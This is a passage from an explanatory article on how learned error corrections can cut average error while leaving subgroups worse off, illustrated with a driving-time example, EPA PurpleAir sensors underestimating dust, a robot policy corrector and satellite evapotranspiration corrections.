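# Whether learned error corrections can hide systematic failure in subgroups

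## How a correction can lower average error while a group gets worse

A learned error correction is a second model, or a fitted formula, added to an existing predictor because replacing it would be expensive or impossible. Weather researchers train neural networks on the errors of physical simulations, hospitals refit old risk scores to new patients, and developers adjust the outputs of large pretrained models that they can query but not retrain. People usually test a correction by checking whether it lowers the average error on held-out records. That average can fall while the predictions for an identifiable part of the population stay bad or get worse.

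The *base predictor* is the existing model, instrument or formula, such as an app that estimates how many minutes a drive will take. A *learned correction* is a term or mapping that someone fits to data and applies to the base predictor's output, such as a rule that subtracts 3 minutes from every estimate. The two together form the *corrected predictor*. The *residual* is the true value minus the prediction for one record, so a drive that takes 26 minutes against an estimate of 30 has a residual of −4. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the residuals, ignoring their signs, so residuals of −4 and +2 give 3. *Mean squared error* is the average of their squares, which gives large errors more weight, and the same two residuals give 10. A *group* is a part of the population whose members share a property, whether or not anyone has labelled it, and *group bias* is the average residual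 within it. If drives over a certain bridge take 4 minutes longer than estimated on average, their group bias is +4.

For predictors that output probabilities, the usual standard is *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the cases that receive a score of 80% should turn out positive (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*).

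### A correction that helps nine drives in ten

Suppose the app's estimates are 4 minutes too long for nine tenths of all drives, and 4 minutes too short for the remaining tenth, the drives over the bridge. Every miss has the same size, so the mean absolute error is 4 and the mean squared error 16, overall and in both groups. The average residual is

0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (+4) = −3.2.

The simplest correction adds one number c to every estimate. The mean squared error is then 0.9 × (−4 − c)² + 0.1 × (4 − c)², which is smallest when c equals the average residual, −3.2. This leaves a residual of −0.8 on the ordinary drives and +7.2 on the bridge drives. The mean squared error is now 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 51.84 = 5.76, down 64% from 16, and the overall bias falls from 3.2 minutes of over-prediction to zero. On the bridge drives, however, the squared error rises from 16 to 51.84.

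The *realized benefit* of a correction on a single record is the base predictor's absolute error minus the corrected predictor's absolute error. Here it is 3.2 minutes for each ordinary drive and −3.2 minutes for each drive over the bridge.

Of the 7.2 minutes of error on the bridge, 4 were there before the correction. They are an *unrepaired failure*, a group error that existed before the correction and remains after it. The correction added the other 3.2 minutes, which are a *worsened failure*. Before the correction, an analyst who checked the overall bias would have found 3.2 minutes and a reason to investigate. The same check now gives zero, which makes the overall bias a *removed signal*, a summary figure that showed something was wrong and no longer does.

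These need not occur together, as two other corrections to the same app show. One subtracts 4 minutes from every estimate. The median residual is −4, so this is the constant correction that minimises absolute error instead of squared error. The other subtracts 4 minutes only from estimates for ordinary drives.

| | No correction | −3.2 on every drive | −4 on every drive | −4 on ordinary drives only |
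|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 4 | 1.44 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error (R) | 16 | 5.76 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Overall bias | −3.2 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Squared error on the bridge | 16 | 51.84 | 64 | 16 |
| R divided by the bridge's share | 160 | 57.6 | 64 | 16 |

Subtracting 4 minutes from every prediction increases the error on the bridge more than the squared-error choice does, but the overall bias of 0.8 is a small sign of the problem. The correction in the last column leaves the failure on the bridge unrepaired and doesn't make anyone worse off. It does harm only if someone takes the overall 1.6 to describe the bridge.

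### The limit that an average sets

The last row of the table is a ceiling. Let a group have share p of the records and mean squared error R_g, and let the rest have R_rest. The overall figure is a weighted average:

R = p × R_g + (1 − p) × R_rest.

Since R_rest cannot be negative, R_g can be at most R/p. The group reaches this limit when the error on all other records is zero, as in the last two columns. After the −3.2 correction, the limit is 57.6 and the bridge error is 51.84, because the ordinary drives still have some error. The limit rises as the group gets smaller. With the same overall error of 5.76, a group of one record in a hundred could have a mean squared error of 576, which corresponds to misses of 24 minutes.

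R/p is only an upper bound on the group's error, so it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate. The −3.2 correction lowered the bound from 160 to 57.6 but more than tripled the group's actual error.

The same division appears in multi-group learning theory, which looks for a single predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best available model for that group. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, bounds each group's excess error multiplied by the group's probability, so a bound of ε becomes ε/γ within a group of probability γ. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) uses a tighter bound. If no group is smaller than a share α, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the α-share of records with the largest losses. For the corrected app and a share of one tenth, that gives 51.84, which is exactly right. Computing this bound doesn't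 require group labels, but it does require the loss of every record, not just a published average.

### Corrections that depend on inputs

Few real corrections are constants. Most take some inputs, here called Z, such as the hour of the day and the length of the route. Write e for the residual of the base predictor, r(Z) for the correction, and m(Z) for the average of e among records with the same Z. The error after correction splits in two:

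E[(e − r(Z))²] = E[(e − m(Z))²] + E[(m(Z) − r(Z))²].

The cross term from expanding the square is zero because, among records with the same Z, m(Z) − r(Z) is constant and e − m(Z) averages zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the correction, and the second is zero when r(Z) = m(Z). The best correction under squared error is therefore the average residual given Z. The −3.2 above is the special case in which Z is empty.

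*Learning Data-Driven Surrogate and Correction Models for Satellite Observations* (Buono, Hollborn and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a correction to RTTOV, a physics model that weather centres use to compute what a satellite should measure above a given atmosphere. The correction is a network trained on the gap between RTTOV's output and the actual measurements. If the network is flexible enough, training moves it toward the average gap for each state of the atmosphere.

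What the best correction leaves behind has a useful property, and a treacherous one. For any function h of the inputs,

E[h(Z) × (e − m(Z))] = E[h(Z) × E[e − m(Z) | Z]] = 0,

because the inner average is zero for every Z. The remaining residuals are therefore uncorrelated with every function of Z. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke state this as a theorem in *Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter of their textbook, and the lecture notes *Conditional Expectation* derive it in a line much like the one above. It follows that an analyst can plot the corrected residuals against the hour, the route length, their squares and their product, and find nothing. The flat plots are a consequence of the algebra. They carry no information about a group that Z does not reveal.

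If bridge drives are equally common at every hour and route length, m(Z) is −3.2 everywhere, the elaborate correction reduces to the constant one, and the bridge keeps its bias of 7.2. Inputs that partly reveal the group can still leave the bridge worse off than no correction would. If q(Z) is the probability that a drive with inputs Z crosses the bridge, then m(Z) = −4 + 8q(Z), and a bridge drive is left with a residual of 8 × (1 − q(Z)). On average, this falls below the original 4 only if the average q for bridge drives is above one half. Suppose a flag is raised for 80% of bridge drives and 10% of the others. Ordinary drives are so numerous that a flagged drive is still more likely than not to be an ordinary one. The best correction that uses the flag lowers the overall squared error to 3.96, better than the constant correction, but leaves the bridge with a bias of 4.95, compared with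 4 under no correction.

Noise in the inputs can have a similar effect even without a hidden variable. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) examines features with the same symmetric noise for everyone. The noise flattens the fitted line, which causes the largest errors for groups whose average is far from the population's. When there are only two groups, the smaller group's average is always further from the population's.

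Before fitting a corrector, it makes sense to check whether Z contains information about the errors. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports such a check for a frozen forecasting model, DLinear, on five standard time series. A regression on summaries of the model's input window predicted the residuals worse than their training mean did. Yet the errors were dependent from one step to the next, so the sequence of past errors contained structure that a corrector restricted to the current window could not use.

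When a probability score is recalibrated, Z is the score alone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split a classifier's expected loss into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible part. The grouping loss is the variance of the true individual probabilities among cases with the same score. Suppose half the patients with a score of 0.8 have a true risk of 0.95 and half have a risk of 0.65. The score is calibrated, and the grouping loss at that score is 0.0225. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) describes such errors as compensating for each other. Recalibration reduces only the calibration loss, so if treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 0.7, the lower-risk half will still receive treatment it should not have, and no new threshold on the score will separate the two halves. Similarly, a language model that grades answers can be perfectly calibrated overall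 and still be biased on a group that its score does not reveal.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) estimated the grouping loss of vision and language networks and found that their errors still varied substantially after recalibration. In ConvNeXt, an image network, the grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss. The method divides the feature space into regions and compares them, so its estimate is a lower bound on the grouping loss.

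### When the inputs include the group

If Z also records whether a drive crosses the bridge, the best correction becomes −4 for ordinary drives and +4 for the bridge, and every residual in this example is zero. More generally, the uncorrelated-residual property implies that the average residual is zero in every group definable from Z, including overlapping groups. This follows from choosing h to be 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. Individual drives may still differ from their estimates, but those differences average to zero within each group.

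That result concerns the exact average m(Z), which a fitted correction only approximates. Buono and colleagues prove that the squared error left by the best correction in a limited class of models equals the measurement noise plus an approximation error, which is the squared distance from the true average residual to the nearest member of the class. This does not determine how the approximation error is distributed across groups, and some groups can get worse. Suppose there are two yes-or-no inputs, night and rain, with all four combinations equally common, and the base predictor is exact except on rainy nights, where the residual is +4. A correction that adds one amount for night and another for rain, plus a constant, cannot represent an error that occurs only when both are present. Its best fit is −1 on dry days, +1 on dry nights and on rainy days, and +3 on rainy nights. The mean squared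 error falls from 4 to 1, and the average residual is zero over all nights and over all rainy periods. But rainy nights are still off by 1, and the three combinations that had been exactly right are now off by 1 as well.

A linear correction guarantees only that the residuals are uncorrelated with the inputs in the form the formula uses. The residuals may still be correlated with other quantities computed from those inputs, and a procedure that searches the residuals for groups can look for these remaining correlations.

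Scarce data is the other obstacle. If a group has 10 records and its residuals have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the average used to correct it has a standard error of 1.9 minutes. With 990 records, the standard error would be 0.19 minutes. Modellers often respond by pulling the estimates for small groups toward the overall estimate. This is usually sensible, but it deliberately leaves some bias in place. If the bridge's correction ends up halfway between the overall correction of −3.2 minutes and its own of +4, it is +0.4, and 3.6 of the original 4 minutes of bias remain.

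Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, simulated what happens when there is too little data for the correction as a whole. With 20 records and a base predictor that was already perfect, the fitted correction raised the mean squared error from 0 to 0.0335. With 20 inputs, 100 records and a poor base predictor, it raised the error from 0.994 to 1.026. Zhou's remedy is to keep the base predictor unless the correction lowers the loss on held-out records, which reduced the error in the first case from 0.0335 to 0.0027. Zhou calls the result safe, meaning that it is not appreciably worse than the base predictor alone. But the comparison pools all records, so the driving app's −3.2 correction would pass easily, because it lowers the overall mean squared error from 16 to 5.76.

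Zhou also derives how large the base predictor's error must be before learning a correction is worthwhile. This threshold shrinks as the number of records n grows, roughly as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures how smooth the error is and d is the number of inputs. If we apply the formula to a group alone, with β and d both 1, a group with a hundredth of the population's records has a threshold about 4.6 times as high, so an error worth correcting in the population can be too small to justify a correction in the group.

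Theorists of multi-group learning tend to allow larger errors on smaller groups. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) seeks guarantees of this kind because a group supplies records roughly in proportion to its probability. Holding every group to the same standard takes many more records. Okoroafor's general algorithm, which is for classifiers rather than corrections specifically, needs a number of records that grows with 1/γ² to reach a given accuracy within every group of probability γ or more. For groups of one tenth, that is a factor of 100, which drops to 10 if each record belongs to a limited number of groups that can be listed.

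*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) attributes gaps in error between groups to the same three causes: a class of models too inflexible to fit both groups, too few records, and missing variables. Each cause needs a different remedy. More records do not help a group that cannot be identified from the inputs, and if the gap comes from missing variables, a model can close it only with new information or by fitting some group worse than it could.

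### Representation error and readout gap

The robotics paper *ReRead* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the two parts of this split names that are also useful outside robotics. It leaves unchanged a pretrained robot policy, a model that turns camera images into arm movements. A second network reads the intermediate computations that the policy stored during its current and two previous decisions, and adds a correction to the proposed movement. The paper divides the policy's squared error into a *representation error*, which would remain after the best possible correction from the stored information, and a *readout gap*, which that correction would remove. These are the two terms of the earlier equation with r set to zero. For the driving app with uninformative inputs, the squared error of 16 splits into a representation error of 5.76 and a readout gap of 10.24. Once Z includes the bridge,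 the representation error is 0 and the readout gap is 16. A trained corrector leaves the representation error plus any shortfall from the best correction, so the error remaining after its correction is an upper limit on the representation error.

Su and colleagues give a small example of a hidden group in their appendix. The correct movement is +1 in one phase of a task and −1 in the other, but both phases look identical at the moment of decision, and the policy proposes 0. The best correction based on the current input alone is also 0, so the squared error stays at 1 and the residuals cancel in the average. The stored computations of the previous step distinguish the phases, and a correction that uses them reduces the error to 0. Su and colleagues then built a task of this kind, in which the scene before grasping a bottle resembles the scene after putting it back. The correction raised success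 from 2% to 50% in simulation and from 0% to 36% on a real robot, with 50 attempts in each case.

On held-out demonstrations from the 11 hardest tasks of a simulated benchmark, the corrector removed 92.45% of the squared error, so the representation error is at most about 7.55% of the original. That figure is an average over tasks, so the limit R/p applies to it too. For a policy called Fast-WAM, average success across all 50 tasks rose from 90.73% to 92.66%, but about half of that gain came from a single task, opening a microwave, where success rose from 45% to 92%. Success fell from 62.5% to 49% at hanging a mug and from 66% to 58% at turning a switch. With 200 attempts per task before and after the correction, the drop on the switch task could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the drop on the mug task.

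Which task gets worse also depends on the base policy. With a different base policy, π0.5, a corrector trained the same way raised average success on the 11 hardest tasks from 30% to 43%. This corrector helped with the mug task, but successful microwave openings fell from 24 to 11 out of 50 attempts.

The decomposition does not explain the worse result on hanging the mug. For Fast-WAM, the correction reduced the movements' squared error against recorded demonstrations on all 11 of the hardest tasks, including hanging the mug and turning the switch. The drop in performance appeared only when the robot acted on its corrected movements.

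## Air-quality sensors corrected for smoke but not for dust

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) corrects the readings of thousands of cheap air sensors with a short formula that it fitted to data. The formula cuts the average error by more than half and works well in wildfire smoke, but in heavy dust it makes the readings less accurate. It is simple enough that anyone can calculate how much of the dust error comes from the formula and how much was already there.

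### From scattered light to mass

A PurpleAir sensor costs about $250. It estimates PM2.5, the mass of airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres in diameter, from the light the particles scatter, without weighing them. A fan draws air past a laser, a photodiode at 90 degrees to the beam measures the scattered light, and software converts that measurement into micrograms per cubic metre, the unit used for all concentrations below.

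The right conversion from scattered light to mass depends on particle size, because large particles scatter less light per microgram than small ones. *An evaluation of the U.S. EPA's correction equation for PurpleAir sensor data* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) cites a laboratory test of the particle counter inside the PurpleAir. The counter's readings were 2.5 times the true mass for wood smoke, but only 0.23 times for an oil mist with much larger droplets.

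The manufacturer calibrates the counters on outdoor air in several Chinese cities. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021) found in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data* that the raw readings are about 40% too high in most of the United States. Particles in typical US air probably scatter more light per microgram than the factory conversion assumes. Particles also scatter more light when they take up water, and the over-reading grew as relative humidity rose from 30% to 80%.

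### How the EPA fitted its formula

Barkjohn and colleagues compared 50 PurpleAir sensors with regulatory monitors at the same 39 sites in 16 states, using almost 12,000 daily averages from September 2017 to January 2020. Iowa supplied 55% of the original data, so they dropped many of its cleaner days to keep it from dominating the fit. They kept days that agencies had flagged as exceptional so that the data would include smoke and dust storms.

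They then tested seven candidate models. The simplest used the reading alone, and the most elaborate combined the reading, humidity, temperature and dew point with all their products, which takes 15 slopes. Adding humidity to the reading brought the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error) of the fit to 2.52, and the most elaborate model only lowered it to 2.42. On states left out of the fitting, the elaborate models did no better than the one with humidity, so the EPA chose that one:

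PM2.5 = 0.524 × reading − 0.0862 × humidity + 5.75,

with humidity in percent, as measured by the sensor itself. The RMSE fell from 8 for the raw data to 3, in air that averaged 9. When Barkjohn and colleagues refitted the model without some of the four-week periods and tested it on those, the average bias fell from 4.2 to zero.

These were serious tests, and some of them looked at groups. A breakdown by region showed that corrected readings in Alaska were about 1 too low on average, mostly because of winter days when they were more than 5 too low. But dust affects a few days in many places, so leaving out a state or a stretch of weeks doesn't isolate it.

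Barkjohn and colleagues also plotted the remaining errors against temperature, humidity and the true concentration, and reported no relationship. But they had fitted the sensor reading to the true concentration and humidity by least squares, which rules out a straight-line trend in the errors against either of those, so only the temperature plot could have shown a missing linear term.

### Six dust events and a dry lake bed

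Jaffe and colleagues picked 50 pollution episodes, each with at least three hours above 40, and paired a PurpleAir with the nearest regulatory monitor, on average 5.4 kilometres away. They used satellite smoke maps, the season, media reports and the share of coarse particles to classify each episode as smoke, ordinary winter pollution or dust. For each type, they regressed the monitor's values on the corrected readings. A slope of 1 means the two agree, and a slope of 5 means the corrected readings have to be multiplied by about 5 to match the monitor. They tested the 2021 formula and a newer version the EPA had adopted for its public map.

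| | Urban winter pollution | Smoke | Dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 16 | 28 | 6 |
| Highest hourly PM2.5 in each event | 47–259 | 60–713 | 52–72 |
| Slope with the 2021 formula, all hours | 1.02 | 1.08 | 4.98 |
| Slope with the newer formula, all hours | 0.95 | 0.81 | 4.99 |

During dust events, the sensors' readings still rose and fell with the monitors' readings. In one event the correlation was 0.82 but the slope was 6.76, so someone who checked only the correlation would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

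All six dust events came from a single Saharan dust cloud that crossed the southern United States in June 2020, which is weak evidence about dust in general. Jaffe and colleagues therefore added three years of data from Keeler, California, beside the dry bed of Owens Lake, where the two instruments are within a few metres of each other. The slope was 0.99 over 1,013 hours that were mostly smoke and 5.6 over 200 hours that were mostly dust. The factor for dust was nearly the same as in the Saharan events, although the dust and the site were different and the instruments were so close together.

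The sensors underestimate dust because large particles scatter most of their light forward, away from the photodiode at the side. The weak fan also draws in fewer of them, and some hit the walls at bends in the air path.

### One dust reading through the formula

Suppose the air is dusty and dry, with a humidity of 20% and a true concentration of 100, and the sensor reads 27. The formula gives

0.524 × 27 − 0.0862 × 20 + 5.75 = 14.15 − 1.72 + 5.75 = 18.2.

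The raw reading was too low by a factor of 3.7, and the corrected value is too low by a factor of 5.5, which is within the range that Jaffe and colleagues measured. The correction increases the error from 73 to 81.8, a realized benefit of −8.8. About 89% of the final error is an unrepaired failure that began in the sensor, and the other 11% is a worsened failure that the formula added.

The regression slopes overstate the harm the formula does. The formula multiplies every reading by 0.524, which nearly doubles the slope, and then adds 5.75, which offsets part of the reduction but doesn't affect the slope. At 20% humidity the formula raises any reading below about 8.5, so it helps a little in a very light dust episode. On the EPA's air quality index, daily averages of 18 and 27 both count as moderate, whereas 100 counts as unhealthy, so the uncorrected reading would have led to the same wrong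 advice.

### Why the formula cannot see dust

The formula's only inputs are the sensor reading and the humidity, and low humidity doesn't distinguish dust from smoke. Wind lifts dust mainly in dry weather, but smoke often arrives in dry air too. In an earlier study of wildfire and other smoke that Barkjohn and colleagues discuss, the median humidity was around 40%. Even if dust always occurred at a distinctive humidity, the humidity term would be too small to correct the error. Lowering the humidity from 100% to 0% adds only 8.6 to the estimate, and the estimate for the dust reading above is 82 too low.

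A more flexible formula with the same two inputs would hardly help. Suppose that, among hours with a reading of 27 and a humidity of 20%, the true concentration averages 18.2 in smoke and ordinary pollution and 100 in dust. If a fraction q of these hours are dust hours, the best single estimate is 18.2 + 81.8q, which is 19.0 when q is 1%. Correction would improve the estimate for dust hours only if they made up more than about 11% of these hours, because only then would the best estimate be higher than the raw 27.

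In the EPA's data, dust was much rarer than that. Barkjohn and colleagues noticed days, mainly in California, when corrected sensors indicated good air but the monitors' readings were near the top of the moderate range. They suspected dust, and reported that these days made up less than 1% of the data. Daily averaging also shrinks such errors, because dust often lasts only a few hours. If the reading is 82 too low for four hours and right for the other twenty, the day's average is off by about 14. If 1% of all days were like that, leaving them out would lower the RMSE from 3.0 to 2.7, and both round to the published 3.

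The 2021 paper discusses the dust failure and calls for further work on dust. But a reader who sees only that the RMSE fell from 8 to 3 and the bias from 4.2 to zero would not guess that the failure exists. The correction also removed the overall bias, which would have given that reader a reason to distrust the raw readings.

### The repair for heavy smoke

The EPA's first repair addressed a different weakness. At very high smoke concentrations the sensor's response stops being proportional, and the 2021 formula gives values that are too low, by about 20% above 600 according to Jaffe and colleagues. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, extended the formula with data from 15 smoke-affected sensors and 13 in ordinary conditions. They kept the old formula for raw readings below 570, used a curve for readings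 of 611 and above,

PM2.5 = 0.000421 × reading² + 0.392 × reading + 3.44,

and blended the two in between. At a raw reading of 1,000 and 50% humidity, the old formula gives 525 and the curve gives 816.

The researchers aimed to keep the average bias within 10% at each boundary of the air quality index and at 500, the level at which California requires outdoor workers to wear respirators. The combined formula met that target and gave the right index category 94% of the time. For 12% of the records in the worst category, "hazardous", its result was still too low.

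This repair was possible because extreme smoke produces extreme readings, so a formula that uses only the reading can switch to the curve when the reading is high enough. But dust at a true concentration of 100 produces a reading of 27, which such a formula cannot distinguish from mild pollution. The newer formula that Jaffe and colleagues tested, a five-part version that also allows for heavy smoke, therefore did not change the dust slope. It reduced the bias above 300 but made readings between 150 and 300 somewhat too high.

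### Recognising dust from particle counts

Besides particle mass, the sensor reports particle counts in six size classes. These counts are inaccurate, and a 10-micrometre particle has less than a 2% chance of being put in the right class. But clean air contains so few coarse particles that the counts in the coarse classes still rise noticeably when dust arrives.

To detect dust, Jaffe and colleagues divided the count of particles above 0.3 micrometres by the count above 5 micrometres. At Keeler, a ratio under 190 usually meant dust, so they multiplied the corrected reading by 5.6 whenever the ratio fell below that. The average shortfall in dust dropped from 51.4 to 1.3. However, they had chosen both the threshold and the multiplier using the Keeler data, and the rule did badly elsewhere. Readings for four of the six Saharan dust events improved moderately but became too high, with slopes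 of 0.46 to 0.72. The original formula had worked well for smoke, but in some smoke events the new rule misclassified smoke as dust and pushed the slope down to between 0.17 and 0.26, which means readings four to six times too high.

Kaur, Mangin and Kelly (2026), in *Correction of PM2.5 underestimation in low-cost sensors under elevated dust loading*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, replaced the fixed cutoff with one that adapts to each sensor. Their method flags an hour as dusty when it meets three conditions:

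- The ratio of coarse to very fine particle mass, calculated from the counts, is unusually high for that sensor. The cutoff is the sensor's median ratio plus 2.5 times the median distance from that median.
- The ratio is also high relative to the PM2.5 reading. This excludes heavy smoke, which can raise the ratio but raises the reading as well.
- The sensor's own humidity reading is below 50%, which corresponds to roughly 70% in the outside air.

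The method uses humidity as one of three conditions. It then divides the ratio by 0.702 times the cutoff and multiplies the reading by the result. This factor is 1.4 for an hour whose ratio is just above the cutoff and 4.3 for one whose ratio is three times the cutoff. For live use, the method takes the median from the previous 14 days.

Kaur and colleagues tested this on 109 sensors at or near 75 monitoring sites. In the flagged hours, the average bias fell by about 50% for 97 sensors, and the RMSE fell by about 30% for 84. The RMSE rose for 23 others, by as much as 15.9. Thirteen sensors ended up reading too high by more than 1 on average. Seven of those had few flagged hours and were in places with little dust, such as Alaska and Vermont. Both measures improved at all 12 sensors that the paper presents as typical of dusty regions, but the readings there remained too low.

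These percentages cover only the hours that the method flagged, so they leave out any dust it missed. They also come from the same hours used to calculate the factor 0.702. The method starts from a different estimate of PM2.5, computed from the particle counts, so these results don't directly show how it would change estimates from the EPA's formula.

The referee Carl Malings wrote in *Comment on egusphere-2025-5063* (2025) that the preprint had not thoroughly examined how well the method detects dust. The revised manuscript tests this on hours when the regulatory monitors indicated severe dust but the sensor showed less than a quarter of the true value. The live version flagged about 90% of these hours at the sensors typical of dusty regions that had the necessary data, and 67% at the other sensors. False alarms are harder to judge. Only about a fifth of the flagged hours at the dusty sites,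 and 11–12% elsewhere, met the definition of severe dust, but around 70% of all flagged hours had a high share of coarse particles. Many of the hours that fell short of the definition were probably milder dust.

### What the public map uses now

The EPA and the US Forest Service show PurpleAir data on the AirNow Fire and Smoke Map, which people consult during wildfires. The EPA's *Technical Approaches for the Sensor Data on the AirNow Fire and Smoke Map*, last updated on 14 August 2026, lists the "extended U.S.-wide correction" for these sensors and mentions no correction for dust.

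*Air Sensor Network Analysis Tool* (Barkjohn, Plessel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the agency's researchers about their analysis software, gives a five-part equation and describes the processing as similar to the map's. The equation's only inputs are the sensor reading and the humidity. For readings below 30, it is identical to the 2021 formula, so a raw reading of 27 at 20% humidity still becomes 18.2. The software also discards data when the sensor's two internal counters disagree strongly, which catches a blocked or broken counter. But dust affects both counters in the same way, and at Keeler they differed by only 4.6% on average.

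The map also displays regulatory monitors. During a dust storm, someone living near one could notice that it reads far higher than the surrounding sensors, but the continental United States has only 2,141 PM2.5 monitoring sites.

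## Satellite water-use estimates corrected by a neural network

The EPA's formula changes every reading, including the dust readings that it makes worse. Developers can try to avoid this harm by adding a *selector*, a rule for whether to apply the correction to each record or keep the base predictor's output. In the September preprint *When Should a Satellite Estimate Be Changed?*, Trotta (2026) tested several selectors on satellite estimates of how much water the land gives off. One selector accepted very large, harmful corrections at a cotton field. In another test, a correction trained on all types of land increased the average error on cropland.

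### The satellite estimate and its correction

Evapotranspiration is the water that leaves the land as vapour, from the soil and through plants. Farmers use estimates of it to schedule irrigation, and water agencies use them to track consumption. The base predictor here is OpenET, a public system covering much of the United States. It combines up to six models that use satellite images and weather data to estimate evapotranspiration for plots 30 metres across.

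The true values come from ground stations, mostly towers that measure the water vapour and heat rising from the land around them. Volk, Huntington and colleagues (2023), in *Post-processed data and graphical tools for a CONUS-wide eddy flux evapotranspiration dataset*, describe how they processed these measurements. The energy leaving a site should match the energy entering it, but the measurements often don't balance. At two of the stations, the measured outgoing energy was 90% and 92% of the available energy. Volk and colleagues adjusted the measurements to close the gap, so the "true" values are themselves corrected. If the adjustment is wrong at some site, a network trained on the residuals may learn the mistake as if it were an error in OpenET.

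Trotta paired OpenET's estimates with 16,366 tower measurements from 151 stations and trained ten small neural networks to predict the residual. The correction is the average of their outputs. Each network has 1,345 adjustable parameters and seven inputs:

- OpenET's own estimate
- the temperature, the wind speed and the vapour pressure deficit, which measures how dry the air is
- reference evapotranspiration, the amount that a standard, well-watered surface would give off in the same weather
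- two numbers that encode the day of the year

The type of land is not among them.

Trotta tested the networks on each year from 2012 to 2020 after training them on earlier years, which gave 7,842 test records from 101 stations. A station could appear in both training and testing, so these tests measure how well the correction works on new dates but not in new places.

### Realized benefit

Let y be the measured value, o the OpenET estimate and g the correction. The realized benefit is then

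D = |y − o| − |y − o − g|.

Let a be 1 if the selector accepts the correction and 0 if it rejects it, so the final estimate is o + a × g. If a is 0, the absolute error is still |y − o|. If a is 1, it is |y − o − g|, which by the definition of D equals |y − o| − D. In both cases, the error is |y − o| − a × D. Averaging over all records gives Trotta's identity:

R(a) = R(o) − E[a × D].

Here R(o) is the mean absolute error of OpenET alone and R(a) is that of the whole system. Rejected corrections count as zero in the last term, so it equals the share of corrections accepted times the average benefit of those accepted. If OpenET's error is 0.8 mm a day and the selector accepts half the corrections, which reduce the error by an average of 0.1 mm a day where they are applied, the system's error is 0.75 mm a day.

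The identity holds for every record, so it also holds within every group. A group is worse off than under the base predictor exactly when the average benefit of its accepted corrections is negative.

The best selector accepts a correction when its expected benefit, given the selector's inputs, is positive. In the driving app example, where the correction is −3.2 minutes, a selector whose inputs identify drives over the bridge would reject the correction for those drives and lower the mean absolute error from 1.44 to 1.12 minutes. If the inputs don't identify those drives, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 3.2 − 0.1 × 3.2 = 2.56 minutes for every drive, so the selector accepts every correction, including those on the bridge.

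It might seem enough to accept a correction whenever the corrected estimate is likely to be accurate. Trotta gives a two-record example of why this fails:

| | Measured | OpenET | Correction | Error after correction | Realized benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Record B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

A rule that accepts only the correction with the smaller remaining error would accept the one for record A, where OpenET was already right, and reject the one for record B, which removes nine tenths of the error. The average error would rise from 5 to 5.05. Accepting only the correction for record B would lower the average to 0.5.

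### How the selectors decide

Trotta's simplest selectors screen out unusual records. Spread95 rejects a correction when the ten networks' outputs differ widely. Support95 rejects it when the record's inputs are far from those of the five most similar training records. The limit for each selector is the 95th percentile of these differences or distances at stations that the networks had not trained on.

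Gain directly predicts the realized benefit of a correction and accepts the correction if the prediction is positive. It is a collection of decision trees whose inputs include the size of the correction, the disagreement between the networks and the distance from the training data. It is trained on corrections at withheld stations because the networks fit their own training records too closely, and corrections at those stations would make the benefit look larger than it is. SupportGain accepts a correction only if both Gain and Support95 accept it.

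Another option is to apply a fraction λ of the correction g, instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. The expected squared error E[(y − o − λg)²] is smallest when λ = E[(y − o)g] / E[g²]. Trotta estimated λ separately for each record, limiting it to between 0 and 1. In an exploratory comparison, this gave an error of 0.806 mm a day, against 0.825 for SupportGain, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. Using the same λ for every record did about as well.

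### Rejecting a correction or withholding an answer

In most research on selective prediction, a model gives no answer for the records it rejects, and researchers measure accuracy only on the rest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that rejecting records this way can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. When a model judged how two sentences relate, answering only the more confident half of cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When a model classified hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model answered fewer cases, because its confident answers for that group were more often wrong.

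*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) gives a numerical example of how this happens. Nine tenths of the records belong to a majority whose outcomes become less predictable as an input X₂ rises, while the minority's outcomes become more predictable. A measure of uncertainty fitted to everyone mostly reflects the majority, so the model keeps records with a low X₂. Those are the minority's least predictable records, so the minority's error rises as the model predicts fewer cases.

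Trotta's system returns the OpenET estimate whenever it rejects a correction, and every record counts toward the score. The system therefore cannot look accurate by leaving out difficult cases, and a group whose corrections are all rejected is no worse off than with OpenET alone. But the mechanism that Shah and colleagues describe could still cause harm. If a correction improves the estimates for most records with certain inputs, Gain will accept it for all of them, including a minority whose estimates it makes worse.

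### Averaging by station and by record

Trotta computes the mean absolute error at each station and then averages these errors across stations. This counts every station equally, whereas pooling all records gives more weight to stations with more records. In the archive that Volk and colleagues describe, the 19 evergreen forest stations average about 1,900 days of measurements each, and the 60 cropland stations average about 1,100. In Trotta's data, cropland provides 38% of the stations but only 32% of the records.

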